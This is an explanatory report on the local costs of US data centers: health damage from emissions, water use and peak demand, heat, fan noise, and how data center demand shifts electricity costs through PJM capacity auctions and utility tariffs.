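When a data center buys power from the grid, researchers have to work out which plants produce more to supply it. They use marginal emission rates, which are estimates of the extra pollution from one more megawatt-hour of demand. Gas or coal plants usually meet that extra demand because wind, solar and nuclear plants already run as much as they can.

Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues use estimates of this kind for 13 regions of the United States, based on the 2023 grid. Each extra megawatt-hour causes between $3.76 and $17.06 of health and other local damage, depending on the region. A 100 MW data center running at 67% of capacity uses about 587,000 megawatt-hours a year, which would cause about $2.2 million of local damage in the region with the lowest damage per megawatt-hour and $10 million in the region with the highest.

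*The Unpaid Toll*, released in December 2024 by Yuelin Han, Shaolei Ren and colleagues, brought such calculations to wide attention. It used an Environmental Protection Agency model that converts emissions into illnesses, deaths and dollars, and estimated that American data centers could impose health costs of more than $20 billion a year by 2030. The team has since revised the paper several times and titled the 2026 version *Health-informed computing*. The $20 billion figure was the upper end of a projection, but it has often been repeated as though it were a measurement. It comes to $33 a megawatt-hour if divided by the 606 terawatt-hours that the consulting firm McKinsey projects data centers will use in 2030. That is about twice the rate of the worst region in the Berkeley data, and different health studies and growth forecasts could account for much of the gap.

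In *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (2026), Nicholas Muller estimated the damage from existing data centers. According to a summary by Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues, he found about $25 billion in damage in 2025 from 250 terawatt-hours of electricity, with Texas and Virginia accounting for 30%. The total includes both greenhouse gases and local air pollution, and does not subtract any benefits.

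Muller's $25 billion estimate works out to $100 per megawatt-hour. The Berkeley paper's figures for past data centers imply only about $10 of local damage per megawatt-hour, which would account for $2.5 billion of Muller's total. Unless Muller's model puts a much higher price on local pollution, most of the rest is climate damage. Climate damage falls on the whole world over many decades, so it should not be added to the health costs of people who live near power plants.

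On-site turbines are not always dirtier than the grid. Per megawatt-hour, nitrogen oxides from the Southaven fleet do about 3.6 times as much health damage as those from grid power. When Qiang and colleagues also count sulfur dioxide and directly emitted particles, which come mostly from coal plants, the fleet and the grid do about equal damage. With selective catalytic reduction (SCR) on every turbine, the fleet would do less harm than the grid.

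### Scale and location

If pollution per megawatt-hour varies more than fourfold between regions, a government might try to steer data centers toward cleaner ones. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues tested how much of the projected growth in damage comes from where companies plan to build, and how much from the amount they plan to build. They write the damage in year *t* as

E_t = Σ φ_j × δ_jt × Q_t

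Here Q_t is the electricity that all data centers use, δ_jt is the share used by data center *j*, φ_j is the damage per megawatt-hour on its regional grid, and Σ means adding up over all data centers. The change between the first year and year *t* then splits into two parts:

ΔE = Σ φ_j × (average δ_j) × ΔQ + Σ φ_j × (average Q) × Δδ_j

Each average is the mean of the first-year and last-year values. The first part is the scale effect, the growth in damage from using more electricity in the same mix of places. The second is the composition effect, the change in damage from a shift in that mix.

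Suppose electricity causes $4 of damage per megawatt-hour in a clean region and $16 in a dirty one. In the first year, data centers use 100 megawatt-hours, half in each region, and cause $1,000 of damage. Later they use 1,000 megawatt-hours, 60% of it in the dirty region, and cause $11,200. With the average of the two years' shares, 45% clean and 55% dirty, each megawatt-hour causes $10.60 of damage, so the 900 extra megawatt-hours account for $9,540 of the increase. The shift of ten percentage points toward the dirty region adds $1.20 per megawatt-hour, or $660 at the average use of 550 megawatt-hours. Growth in electricity use therefore accounts for about 94% of the total increase of $10,200.

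In the projection based on real announcements, scale accounts for about 97% of the growth from 2024 to 2030 and location for about 3%, for both carbon and local pollution. From 2010 to 2025, changes in location reduced damage by about 4% for carbon and 12% for local pollution. The split would change little if companies built only some of the announced sites, as long as those sites had the same geographic distribution as the full list. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues' forecast of total growth is much less reliable. They report a 61-fold rise in carbon emissions, which is hard to reconcile with their own electricity totals, which grow only about ninefold from 2025 to 2030.

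The 3% does not establish their conclusion that steering data centers to better locations would do little for the national footprint. It measures how far the planned mix of locations differs from the present one, so a small figure means only that companies intend to keep building on grids about as dirty as those they use now. In the two-region example, location explains only 6% of the growth, yet a government that sent every data center to the clean region would cut the later damage from $11,200 to $4,000.

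The regional figures give a rough upper limit on what steering data centers to cleaner regions could achieve. If every new data center went to the cleanest region, local damage would fall by more than half and carbon by perhaps 15 to 27%. No region could take them all, and adding that much demand would make its grid dirtier, so a real policy would achieve much less, though it could still achieve more than 3%. The conclusion about scale holds up better in another respect, because if total demand grows several times over, total damage would be higher than it is today even if damage per megawatt-hour were halved.

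These findings do not rule out severe harm at one site. The Southaven fleet's estimated $49 million a year is about 0.2% of Muller's national total, so removing it would barely change that total. The Berkeley analysis would not capture the fleet's exhaust, because it treats every data center as a customer of its regional grid. It also states that its estimates do not identify which communities receive the pollution. Two plans with the same national damage can have very different effects on 116,000 people in Memphis and Southaven.

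Siting policy can therefore have two aims that need different tools. A government could reduce the national total by steering large loads toward clean grids or slowing construction. It could protect neighbors by limiting how close turbines can be to homes and requiring the approving state to count people across the state line. A data center could meet the first aim by joining a clean regional grid and still fail the second by running its own turbines next to a school.

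The formula also holds the damage per megawatt-hour in each region fixed, so it has no term for cleaner equipment. SCR would prevent most of the estimated deaths from the Southaven fleet without moving turbines or reducing computing, but an analysis that divides all growth between scale and location cannot show this. Equipment matters more as developers build more of their own power plants. By mid-2026 they had 189 GW of gas capacity in development to supply data centers directly. At Southaven's estimated rate of 3.4 deaths a year per gigawatt without SCR, a tenth of that capacity would cause about 64 deaths a year. Many of these plants will never open, and others will have SCR or stand farther from cities.

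## Accounts of water use, heat and noise

Neighbors of a data center have to live with the effects of its cooling as well as its exhaust. The operator has to move the chips' heat outdoors, and the cooling method largely determines how much water the site takes, how much extra electricity it buys, how warm the air is downwind and how much noise the fans make.

### Water withdrawn and water consumed

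Water withdrawal is all the water a site takes from a river, an aquifer or a utility. Water consumption is the part that does not go back, usually because it evaporates. The rest is discharge, which mostly flows to the town's sewage plant. Many published figures for "water use" do not specify whether they measure withdrawal or consumption. The distinction matters more for data centers than for most customers, because data centers consume a larger share of what they withdraw. Cooley and Shimabuku (2026), of the Pacific Institute, a water research group, collected figures for 65 large facilities in *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* Among the 36 with figures for both withdrawal and consumption, the typical facility consumed 74% of what it withdrew. Other customers of American public water systems consume about 12%, according to *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), which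 shares some authors with *The Unpaid Toll*.

Data centers also use water indirectly, at the power plants that supply them. Steam plants evaporate water for cooling, and reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams lose water to evaporation. Chip factories use water too, but few estimates include it.

### Evaporation, closed loops and electricity

*Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) describes how heat passes through three loops in a conventional large data center. In the first, air or liquid carries heat away from the chips. A second loop of chilled water carries it to a refrigeration machine called a chiller. A third loop carries it from the chiller to an outdoor cooling tower, where warm water falls through moving air. Some of the water evaporates and takes the heat with it. The minerals in that water stay behind, so the operator regularly drains the tower and tops it up.

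Companies often describe new AI sites as "closed-loop", meaning the same liquid circulates through sealed pipes. Filling the pipes takes little water. Masanet estimates that the chilled-water loop at a site with 100 MW of IT power needs at most 1.5 million liters, about what eight American homes use indoors in a year. But a sealed loop only carries the heat outside the building. There the operator can use a dry cooler, which blows outdoor air over the pipes without evaporating water, or can spray water to help with cooling. Han and colleagues describe a site that recirculates its cooling water but has still reserved 8 million gallons a day for the hottest weather.

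A dry cooler can't bring the liquid below the temperature of the outdoor air, so on hot days the chillers use a lot of electricity. Evaporation cools the liquid further with less electricity. Han and colleagues cite a company's statement that evaporative cooling at its Louisiana campuses will cut electricity demand by 25 to 35% at summer peaks. Over a whole year, the extra electricity needed for dry cooling is a smaller share. In Nevada, a data center that relies mainly on dry cooling used 6 to 10% more electricity per unit of computing than another of the same company's sites that relies heavily on evaporation.

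Saving water on site therefore raises water consumption at power plants, but usually by less than the amount saved. Suppose dry cooling saves 1 liter for each kilowatt-hour (kWh) the computers use, and adds 0.1 kWh to electricity use. The switch would increase total water consumption only if the power plant consumed more than 10 liters per kWh. Coal plants consume between 0 and 2.4 liters per kWh depending on the region, according to *Balancing Bits and Drops* (2026), and Masanet finds values below 5 for the common alternatives to hydropower. But the extra consumption may occur in another river basin, as *Data center cooling choices shift water impacts across the grid* (2026) emphasizes. The main drawback of dry cooling is that it adds load to the grid on the afternoons when spare capacity is lowest.

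Newer chips may ease this conflict. Masanet calculates that if the liquid entering the racks can be as warm as 45°C, dry coolers can cool it enough without a chiller in outdoor air of up to 40°C. Han and colleagues caution that air still has to cool 20% or more of the load in liquid-cooled AI racks.

### Why the hottest day matters more than the year

A site with 100 MW of IT power running at full load uses 876 million kWh a year (100,000 kW × 8,760 hours). At 1 liter of water per kWh, it consumes 876 million liters a year, or 2.4 million liters (about 630,000 gallons) a day. *Data Centers and Water* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) cites a close estimate from the International Energy Agency, which equates the water consumption of a site this size to that of 2,600 households.

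Another site might use dry cooling for most of the year and evaporate water only on the 30 hottest days. In this example, both sites consume 1.8 liters per kWh in such weather.

| 100 MW of IT power | Evaporates all year | Evaporates on 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Consumed in a year | 876 million liters | 130 million liters |
| Average day | 2.4 million liters | 0.36 million liters |
| Hottest day | 4.3 million liters | 4.3 million liters |
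| Hottest day ÷ average day | 1.8 | 12 |

The seasonal site consumes 85% less water over the year than the other, but the local utility needs pipes and treatment plants of the same size for both. If the sites consume three quarters of the water they withdraw, each needs about 1.5 million gallons on the hottest day. Han and colleagues found that the peaking factor, the ratio of peak to average daily water use, often reaches 6 at real data centers and sometimes exceeds 10. They estimated that a 100 MW site needs roughly 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons on its peak day, and more than 5 million in hot climates.

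Few towns have that much spare water capacity. In the latest national survey, from 2006, water systems serving 10,000 to 50,000 people had an average of 0.84 million gallons a day of unused treatment capacity on their peak day, and those serving 3,300 to 10,000 people had 0.68 million. Han and colleagues think the situation is similar or tighter now, because utilities tend to expand capacity only as fast as their populations grow. Water is also harder than electricity to bring in from far away.

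A utility can expand its water capacity, but this can be expensive. One Wisconsin town had less than 2 million gallons a day left when a developer requested 1.2 million, and the upgrades cost the developer more than $100 million. The Indiana site with the 8-million-gallon reservation may not be able to run at full capacity until new supplies arrive in 2031. Across the country, data centers could need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new capacity by 2030 if their water use per unit of computing stays at the 2024 level. For comparison, New York City uses about 1,000 million gallons a day. If water use per unit of computing falls by 10% a year, data centers would need 227 to 604 million.

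These are estimates of the capacity utilities would need, and most of it would go unused for much of the year. Masanet notes that data centers can also reduce their peak demand by filling storage tanks in advance.

### National estimates

No agency collects water figures for individual American data centers in one place, as Trygve M. (2026) explains in *Analyst Notes* for USAFacts, a nonprofit that publishes government data. Researchers instead estimate water use from electricity use. For on-site water, they multiply IT electricity by liters per kWh, a ratio called water usage effectiveness (WUE). For water used at power plants, they multiply the site's total electricity by the plants' liters per kWh.

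| Estimate | Year | What it counts | Billion gallons a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, cited by ITIF's *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026) | 2023 | Consumed on site | 17.4 |
| Same | 2023 | Consumed at power plants | 211 |
| Guidi and Dominici, in Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026) | Not stated | 472 large sites, on site | About 20 |
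| Same | Not stated | 472 large sites, at power plants | About 59 |
| Han and colleagues | 2030 | Consumed on site | 60–110 |
| Masanet's range of published assumptions | 2030 | Consumed on site | 17–400 |

Estimates of data centers' present on-site water use agree fairly well. Estimates of the water used by the power plants that supply them differ more than threefold, partly because they cover different sets of data centers. Hydropower could explain much of the remaining difference. Masanet shows that an American hydroelectric plant consumes 84 liters per kWh if the analyst attributes all the evaporation from its reservoir to electricity, but 4.3 liters if the analyst subtracts what the land lost before the dam and divides the remainder among electricity, irrigation, flood control and other uses. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, adds that the Berkeley Lab figure leaves out on-site power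 plants and companies' contracts for particular sources of electricity.

Forecasts of water use in 2030 differ by a factor of more than 20. Differences in forecast electricity demand account for a factor of two, and differences in cooling assumptions account for a factor of eleven. The highest forecast assumes mostly air-cooled servers and evaporative cooling, using 2.5 liters of water per kWh. The lowest assumes a rapid shift to advanced liquid cooling, using 0.22 liters per kWh. Analysts also disagree about whether AI will raise or lower average water use per kWh. Cooley and Shimabuku cite about 1.8 liters per kWh for AI data centers, five times the 2023 national average, because AI chips give off more heat in less space. Masanet expects AI to lower the average because its chips tolerate warmer cooling liquid.

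A rough calculation supports the lower end of Han and colleagues' range. In Berkeley Lab's latest *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) expect electricity use to grow from 192 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 649 in 2030. Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) estimates current on-site water consumption at 17 to 19 billion gallons. If that grew at the same rate as electricity use, it would reach 58 to 64 billion gallons by 2030.

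The choices of a few companies could substantially change total water use. In Han and colleagues' data for five large operators, the company that consumed the most water per kWh among the three biggest electricity users consumed 1.13 liters per kWh, while another consumed 0.10. The first accounted for about 35% of the five companies' computing energy and 73% of their water. Some of these figures are estimates, but climate alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

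### Building in dry places

*Balancing Bits and Drops* matched 4,147 American data centers to monthly data on water stress, a measure of how much of the available supply people already use. Nearly 75% of the sites face stress in at least one month a year, about 30% face extreme stress in at least one month, and 12% face stress all year. Cooley and Shimabuku cite a Bloomberg analysis that found two thirds of the data centers built or in development since 2022 are in areas of high water stress.

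These figures lack a comparison with the share of Americans, or of other businesses, in equally water-stressed places. Large parts of Texas, Arizona and California are dry and populous, so almost any industry that builds near customers and power lines would have a large share of its sites in such places. The 75% figure is therefore poor evidence that developers seek out dry places, but it suggests, as Cooley and Shimabuku conclude, that water has not been a major factor in their choices. A dry-cooled site in a desert may also take less water from the local supply than an evaporatively cooled one beside a river.

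### The Dalles

Direct records of how much water a town has supplied to a data center are rare. The best known come from The Dalles, an Oregon town of about 16,000 people on the Columbia River. Google opened a data center there in 2006 that Cooley and Shimabuku count as the first hyperscale one. The city long treated the company's water use as a trade secret and went to court to keep it from a newspaper, *The Oregonian*. It settled in late 2022 and released the figures. Google had used 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's total and nearly three times as much as in 2017.

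That is just under a million gallons on an average day, eight times the median for the 65 facilities in Cooley and Shimabuku's data. The largest facility in their data withdraws 3.9 million gallons a day, about four times as much as this one. Google now publishes annual water figures for individual facilities, but these don't show summer peaks. Water supply is still a constraint. Han and colleagues describe an Oregon town, evidently The Dalles, that can't enlarge its reservoir without federal approval because the reservoir is on federal land.

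### Farms, golf courses and office buildings

Industry representatives reply that data centers use little water compared with farms or golf courses, and at national scale they are right. Irrigation and power plants each account for more than 40% of the water withdrawn in the contiguous United States. ITIF estimates that data centers account for less than 1% of national water consumption, including the water that power plants consume to supply them. The Congressional Research Service's estimate of about 2% for on-site use alone can't be correct, because it implies that the whole country consumes about 850 billion gallons a year. Han and colleagues' figures imply that customers of public water systems alone consume around 1,500 billion.

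The comparison with farms can also hold locally, where both draw on the same aquifer. The 100 MW site that evaporates water all year consumes about as much as 120 acres of alfalfa in the Arizona desert, where the crop uses roughly six feet of water a year. If the site replaced a larger irrigated farm, the aquifer would lose less water.

The comparison with farm water use fails where the shortage is in treatment plants and pipes. Farms mostly pump untreated water from their own wells or canals, so cutting their use does not expand a town's treatment capacity. Public systems supply an estimated 97% of the water that American data centers use on site. In Newton County, Georgia, a single request for 6 million gallons a day could have used up the whole surplus, and a representative of the water authority told reporters, "we just don't have the water." A planned site in Virginia may take 30 times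 as much as its town's largest current customer, a bottling company. Opponents of permits now often cite such numbers.

Industry groups also cite JLARC's finding that most data centers in Virginia use no more water than a large office building. Cooley and Shimabuku object that large data centers withdraw far more than most commercial buildings. Both claims can be true, because JLARC's "most" includes many small or dry-cooled sites, while the 65 facilities belong mainly to the biggest technology companies. The 65 are therefore the better guide for a town facing an AI campus.

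### The "data heat island"

Heat from AI data centers may also reach people living nearby. *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues, 2026) reports that the land surface around these sites warms by an average of 2.07°C after they open. The rise is still 1°C at 4.5 km, and more than 340 million people live within 10 km and could be affected. The study used satellite readings of land surface temperature from 2004 to 2024. From a list of more than 11,000 data centers, it kept the 8,472 outside dense urban areas to reduce interference from traffic and home heating. For each site, it compared the months around the opening with the average of the previous five years.

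Marinoni and colleagues had no control group of similar places that never received a data center, whereas Qiang and colleagues compared the area around the Southaven turbines with a ring farther out. Writing for Uptime Institute, which serves the data center industry, Judge (2026) adds in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect* that most of the sites use only 10 to 20 MW and predate the AI boom. Judge argues that concrete roofs and car parks, which absorb sunlight, could account for the warming without any waste heat.

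Waste heat is far too small to explain the warming. Spread over a circle with a radius of 4.5 km, 20 MW comes to 0.3 watts per square meter, a tiny fraction of average sunlight. Judge's explanation does not fit well either, because builders finish the roof before the site opens and a car park would not warm fields 4 km away. It is also odd that every site warmed by at least 0.3°C, since ordinary weather should have left some of them cooler. Part of the effect may come from other development nearby or from how the researchers processed the data.

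Measurements of air temperature give a more credible picture. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) describes a study in which David Sailor and colleagues drove cars fitted with fast sensors upwind and downwind of four Phoenix-area sites at the same time, between June and October 2025. The sites ranged from 36 to 169 MW and relied mainly on air cooling. Air downwind was 1.3 to 1.6°F (0.7 to 0.9°C) warmer on average and up to 4°F warmer at times, and the warming was detectable up to a third of a mile away. Four sites in one desert city are a small sample, and hot pavement on the sites may have contributed to the warming. The result still supports a warming effect on the nearest streets, but at a much shorter range than the satellite study suggested. Sites that evaporate water release much of their heat as vapor, so switching to dry cooling probably makes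 the nearby air warmer.

### Noise

Cooling fans are also a main source of data center noise, along with transformers and, at some sites, gas turbines. In October 2026, Bray and Dominici's *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers* reviewed the public record and found readings from 39 to more than 70 dB(A). The readings can't be averaged or ranked because some people measured beside the equipment and others at homes. They also measured for different lengths of time, often with uncalibrated consumer meters. No reading came from a peer-reviewed study with calibrated instruments.

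Complaints depend more on the type of sound than on its loudness. Most describe a constant hum, usually between 70 and 140 hertz. The frequency of a fan's tone in hertz is its number of blades times its revolutions per minute, divided by 60, so a six-blade fan at 1,180 revolutions per minute produces a tone of 118 hertz. Consultants found that tone in broadcast audio from a site in North Dakota. The dB(A) scale gives less weight to low frequencies because human ears are less sensitive to them, but low sounds travel far and pass easily through walls. A site can therefore meet a dB(A) limit and still keep people awake. At one campus in Loudoun County, Virginia, an official measured 51 to 53 dB(A) at a property line where the limit is 55, and residents still reported a hum and vibration.

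New, quieter fans cut the noise beside Amazon's data centers in Prince William County, Virginia, by about 10 dB(A). Residents put the cost at $30 million.

Bray and Dominici found no study that links measured data center noise to health outcomes. Research shows that road, rail and aircraft noise can disturb sleep, and studies of other low-frequency sources consistently find annoyance, with weaker evidence for lost sleep. It is reasonable to hypothesize that data center noise has similar effects, but nobody can yet estimate how many people it harms. The public record consists mostly of places where somebody complained, so it can't be used to estimate how many data centers are quiet. Bray and Dominici propose starting with at least a week of continuous night measurements at three to five named sites with different cooling systems.

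## Price statistics and tariff cases: who pays for the power and who gains

A data center can affect electricity bills several states away, while its noise and warm air fade within about a mile. Customers on a shared grid jointly pay for the power plants and lines that serve them, so one very large new customer changes what the others owe.

### Four ways to change other people's bills

A data center can raise the wholesale price that utilities pay power plants for energy. In much of the United States, a regional grid operator calls on the cheapest plants first and pays every plant the price of the most expensive one it needs. A data center that uses power around the clock pushes the operator toward costlier plants, and the higher price applies to everyone's electricity.

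Some regions also hold capacity auctions, which pay plants for promising to be available when demand peaks. Every seller receives the same price here too. Suppose an auction buys 100 units at $200 each, for $20,000. A data center raises demand to 103 units, and because few spare plants remain, the price climbs to $300. The data center pays $900 for its 3 units. The other customers pay $30,000 for their 100 units, $10,000 more than before.

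A new data center may also require grid upgrades. The developer may pay for the line to its site, but larger lines and substations upstream serve many customers, and regulators often spread their cost among all of them. Utilities must start building years before a data center opens, and if it never does, the remaining customers may have to pay for unneeded plants and lines.

A large customer can also lower other customers' bills by sharing fixed costs, such as the loans on existing plants and lines. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $500 million a year and sells 10 billion kWh, or 5 cents per kWh. A data center adds 2 billion kWh a year, a steady draw of about 228 MW, and pays the same rate as everyone else.

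| Case | Fixed costs a year | Sales in kWh | Fixed cost per kWh | Home using 10,000 kWh a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $500 million | 10 billion | 5.0 cents | $500 |
| It joins, nothing to build | $500 million | 12 billion | 4.2 cents | $417 |
| It joins, $100 million a year of new costs | $600 million | 12 billion | 5.0 cents | $500 |
| It joins, $150 million a year of new costs | $650 million | 12 billion | 5.4 cents | $542 |
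| The utility builds, the data center never opens | $650 million | 10 billion | 6.5 cents | $650 |

Selling the added 2 billion kWh at the old average rate of 5 cents brings in $100 million, so other customers break even if the new costs are also $100 million. They gain if the new cost per added kWh is below 5 cents and lose if it is above. In the $150 million case it is 7.5 cents, so they lose.

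### Where growth has lowered rates

Grids with spare capacity resemble the second row of the table. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the states where electricity use grew most between 2019 and 2024 tended to see average retail prices fall after inflation. Low prices also attract large customers, so they may have caused some of that growth. A working paper from the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, also complicates the link between the AI boom and rising bills, according to Fortune (2026). The same article cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the buildout will raise electricity costs by 6% between 2026 and 2027 and another 3% by 2028. The paper and the projection could both be right, since the first data centers on a grid use up the spare capacity that made them cheap to serve.

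*Processing Power*, a Federal Reserve working paper, simulates the country's wholesale electricity markets plant by plant and hour by hour, always running the cheapest plants available. It finds that existing data centers have raised wholesale prices by 3 to 5% on average, and by much more near the main data center corridors. If companies build the data centers they have proposed and use them heavily, the increase could reach 50% by 2028. Retail bills would rise by a smaller percentage because they also cover wires and other fixed costs.

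### Counties with and without data centers, 1995 to 2020

Comparing counties can reveal local effects that a model of power plants leaves out. In *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026) followed about 3,100 American counties from 1995 to 2005, 2010, 2015 and 2020. They used a commercial database to locate data centers, added up the centers' estimated revenue by county, and matched the totals to data on jobs, incomes, house prices and electricity prices.

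Companies choose counties with good prospects, so a plain comparison would credit data centers with growth that would have happened anyway. Alvarez and colleagues therefore used only the part of data center growth that they could predict from two outside influences, an approach economists call a shift-share design. The first influence was a county's closeness to a long-distance fiber-optic hub, multiplied by the growth of data center revenue in China. The second was the county's share of the country's urban college population in 1980, multiplied by revenue growth in the rest of the world. Chinese growth tracks the worldwide demand that draws builders to well-connected places, but it does not depend on conditions in any one American county.

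The table gives the estimated effect, by 2020, of a roughly 2.7-fold increase in a county's cumulative data center revenue.

| Outcome | All counties compared | Counties compared within the same state |
|---|---|---|
| Total jobs | +3.9% | +2.6%, could be chance |
| Data-processing jobs | +29% | +25% |
| Construction jobs | +7% | +0.3%, could be chance |
| Number of business establishments | +6% | +6% |
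| Total wages reported to tax authorities | +6% | +6% |
| House price growth since 1995 | +18 percentage points | +14 percentage points |
| Electricity price | +0.009 | +0.001, could be chance |

The estimated gain in construction jobs was 60% by 2005 but shrank to 5% by 2015. House prices rose an average of 109% over the whole period, so 18 points is a substantial addition. That increase benefits owners at the expense of renters and first-time buyers.

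The 0.009 effect of data centers on electricity prices reported by Alvarez and colleagues is probably a rise of about 0.9 cents per kWh, although they describe their figures as approximate percentage changes, which would make it 0.9%. If the figures were percentages, the average county's price would have risen only 3.8% in 25 years, while the national average went from about 7 cents per kWh to more than 10. The paper uses a mathematical transformation that leaves very small numbers almost unchanged, so if the prices were in dollars per kWh, the average rise would be 3.8 cents, which fits the national record. For a home using 10,000 kWh a year, an effect of 0.9 cents per kWh adds about $90, compared with roughly $10 if the effect is 0.9%.

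On either reading, the effect nearly disappears when counties are compared only with others in the same state. State policy, fuel mix and geography strongly affect electricity prices, and the counties with the most data centers may be in states where prices rose for other reasons. But utilities often charge the same rates across many counties. If a data center raises those rates, customers in neighboring counties pay the increase too, and a within-state comparison cannot detect it. The paper does not settle whether data centers raised local bills.

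In a revised version, Alvarez and colleagues replaced both predictors with a measure based on terrain that made long fiber routes cheap to build, access points into the fiber network, and the growth of large facilities abroad. This measure is more credible because it does not systematically predict how counties fared before the modern expansion. The gains in jobs and house prices persist, public water withdrawals rise, and electricity prices go up only later. The delay is plausible because utilities need time to build and then to get regulators' approval for higher rates.

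### The PJM auctions

PJM Interconnection runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, including Virginia and Ohio, and is the country's largest electricity market. Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that audits PJM, reported in August that the total wholesale cost of power per megawatt-hour was 46.5% higher in the first seven months of 2026 than a year earlier, although electricity use grew by only 1.8% (*Market Monitor Report*, 2026).

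| Dollars per megawatt-hour, January to July | 2025 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 51.51 | 75.47 | 23.96 |
| Capacity | 8.11 | 19.34 | 11.23 |
| Transmission | 18.24 | 19.38 | 1.14 |
| Other | 1.71 | 2.34 | 0.63 |
| Total | 79.57 | 116.53 | 36.96 |

Monitoring Analytics calculates that the total price would have been $106.05 per MWh without the effect of data centers on capacity auctions. The difference of $10.48 per MWh, or 9% of the total price, came to about $5.1 billion over the seven months. At that rate, a home using 10,000 kWh a year would pay about $105 more a year if its supplier bought all its capacity at auction and passed on the full cost.

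The 9% excludes any effect on energy or transmission prices (Utility Dive, 2026), so the full effect of data centers is probably larger. But they should not be blamed for the whole 46.5% increase, most of which came from energy. In the first half of the year, 45% of the rise in the real-time energy price came from a penalty that PJM's software applies when a power line is over its limit, and another 35% came from fuel and similar costs. Many of the violations occurred during a severe winter storm in January. Monitoring Analytics argues that PJM often triggers the penalty when it should not, by lowering the limits of its lines. Data centers may still have contributed, since lines in northern Virginia's "Data Center Alley" were over their limits for several hours on May 26.

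Capacity prices are easier to trace to data centers. According to a report by New Jersey's utility regulator, *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), the auction price of capacity rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to $269.92 for 2025–26. It has since stayed above $320, and only a temporary cap kept it from going higher. The July 2026 auction reached the cap of $325. PJM bought 138,318 MW for 2028–29, which at that price costs $16.4 billion for the year.

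Monitoring Analytics attributes $6.3 billion of that, or 38%, to data centers. Across the last four auctions, the figure is $29.4 billion, almost half of the $63.6 billion total (Howland, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*, 2026). These sums overstate what households pay on the data centers' behalf. The data centers buy some of the extra capacity themselves, and PJM (2026) notes that customers whose suppliers own plants or hold long-term contracts do not pay the auction price. The rest is largely a transfer from customers to the owners of existing power plants.

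Some critics blame the auction itself. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rebuilt PJM's planning model and estimate that its errors cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells energy data, and their rebuilt model is available only to paying customers. Their estimate cannot simply be subtracted from the monitor's, because the two can include the same dollars when a price spike requires both rising demand and a flawed auction.

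### Paying for data centers that may not come

The auctions buy capacity nearly two years ahead, so the price depends on forecasts. Developers often apply to several utilities for the same project, so the forecasts can count it more than once. RTO Insider cites a former Google executive's estimate that there could be five to ten times as many requests as data centers actually built. It adds that PJM barely reduced the numbers its utilities supplied for its 2025 forecast.

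Forecasts have since fallen sharply. In 2026 PJM planned a special purchase of 6,800 MW of new supply to cover a shortfall driven by data centers. After utilities lowered their forecasts for large customers, analysts at the bank Jefferies said the purchase might be as small as 630 MW, according to Howland's *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026). If PJM had already signed contracts for the full amount, customers could have owed money for over 6,000 MW of supply built for demand that utilities no longer expected. In November, the market monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast. They warned that holding the auction as planned could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily, as Howland reported in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (2026).

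The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate transmission, has issued an order on how PJM treats large customers. Consumer advocates from five states objected that the order did not address who pays for upgrades to the wider network, according to Howland's *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (2026). Transmission made up only 3% of PJM's cost increase in 2026, but that year's bills are a poor guide to what new lines will cost, because the lines take years to build and their owners recover the cost over decades.

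### Special tariffs and company promises

PJM sets wholesale prices, but state regulators decide how utilities divide the costs among their customers. Some regulators have approved separate tariffs (a utility's official prices and conditions) for large users. These tariffs usually require large users to sign long contracts, pay a minimum bill even if they use little power, and post money in advance that the utility keeps if they leave.

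In the imagined utility above, a regulator could charge the data center the full $150 million of new costs, and the other customers would still pay 5 cents. If the data center also paid $50 million toward the existing system, the other customers' rate would fall to 4.5 cents. With a minimum bill, the data center would owe most of that money even if it were half empty.

Ohio adopted a data center tariff for the utility AEP Ohio in July 2025. For up to 12 years, new data centers above 25 MW must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they sign up for, whether they use it or not. The utility's list of requests then shrank from about 30 GW to 13 GW. That suggests many requests were speculative, though some developers may have moved to other states or decided to generate their own power. It is too early to tell from bills whether the tariff has protected households.

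Some companies have also promised to cover the costs their data centers create. In January 2026, Microsoft said it would ask utilities and regulators to set its rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers, and would not ask local governments to cut its property taxes. A promise like this covers the costs that a utility can trace to one customer, but not the effect on auction prices. In the auction example, the data center pays in full for its 3 units, and the other customers still pay $10,000 more.

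Only new supply or lower demand can prevent that increase. Monitoring Analytics wants new data centers either to bring their own generation or to buy supply separately through 15-year contracts, according to BTW Media. PJM's staff suggest a milder rule, under which large customers would post financial security for the capacity they plan to buy, Utility Dive reports. PJM also says its special purchase of new supply will work only if the 13 states it serves protect ordinary customers from cost shifts, according to Howland's *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (2026).

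### What one county received

Local officials often accept a data center for its tax revenue and jobs. Meta broke ground in 2017 on a campus in Sarpy County, Nebraska, and invested more than $2.5 billion in it, according to Bahar and Wright's *Data Centers And Local Labor Markets*. Construction employed over 1,300 people at its peak, and the finished campus employs just over 300. That is about $8 million of investment per permanent job. Meta also gave $4.1 million to local schools and nonprofits.

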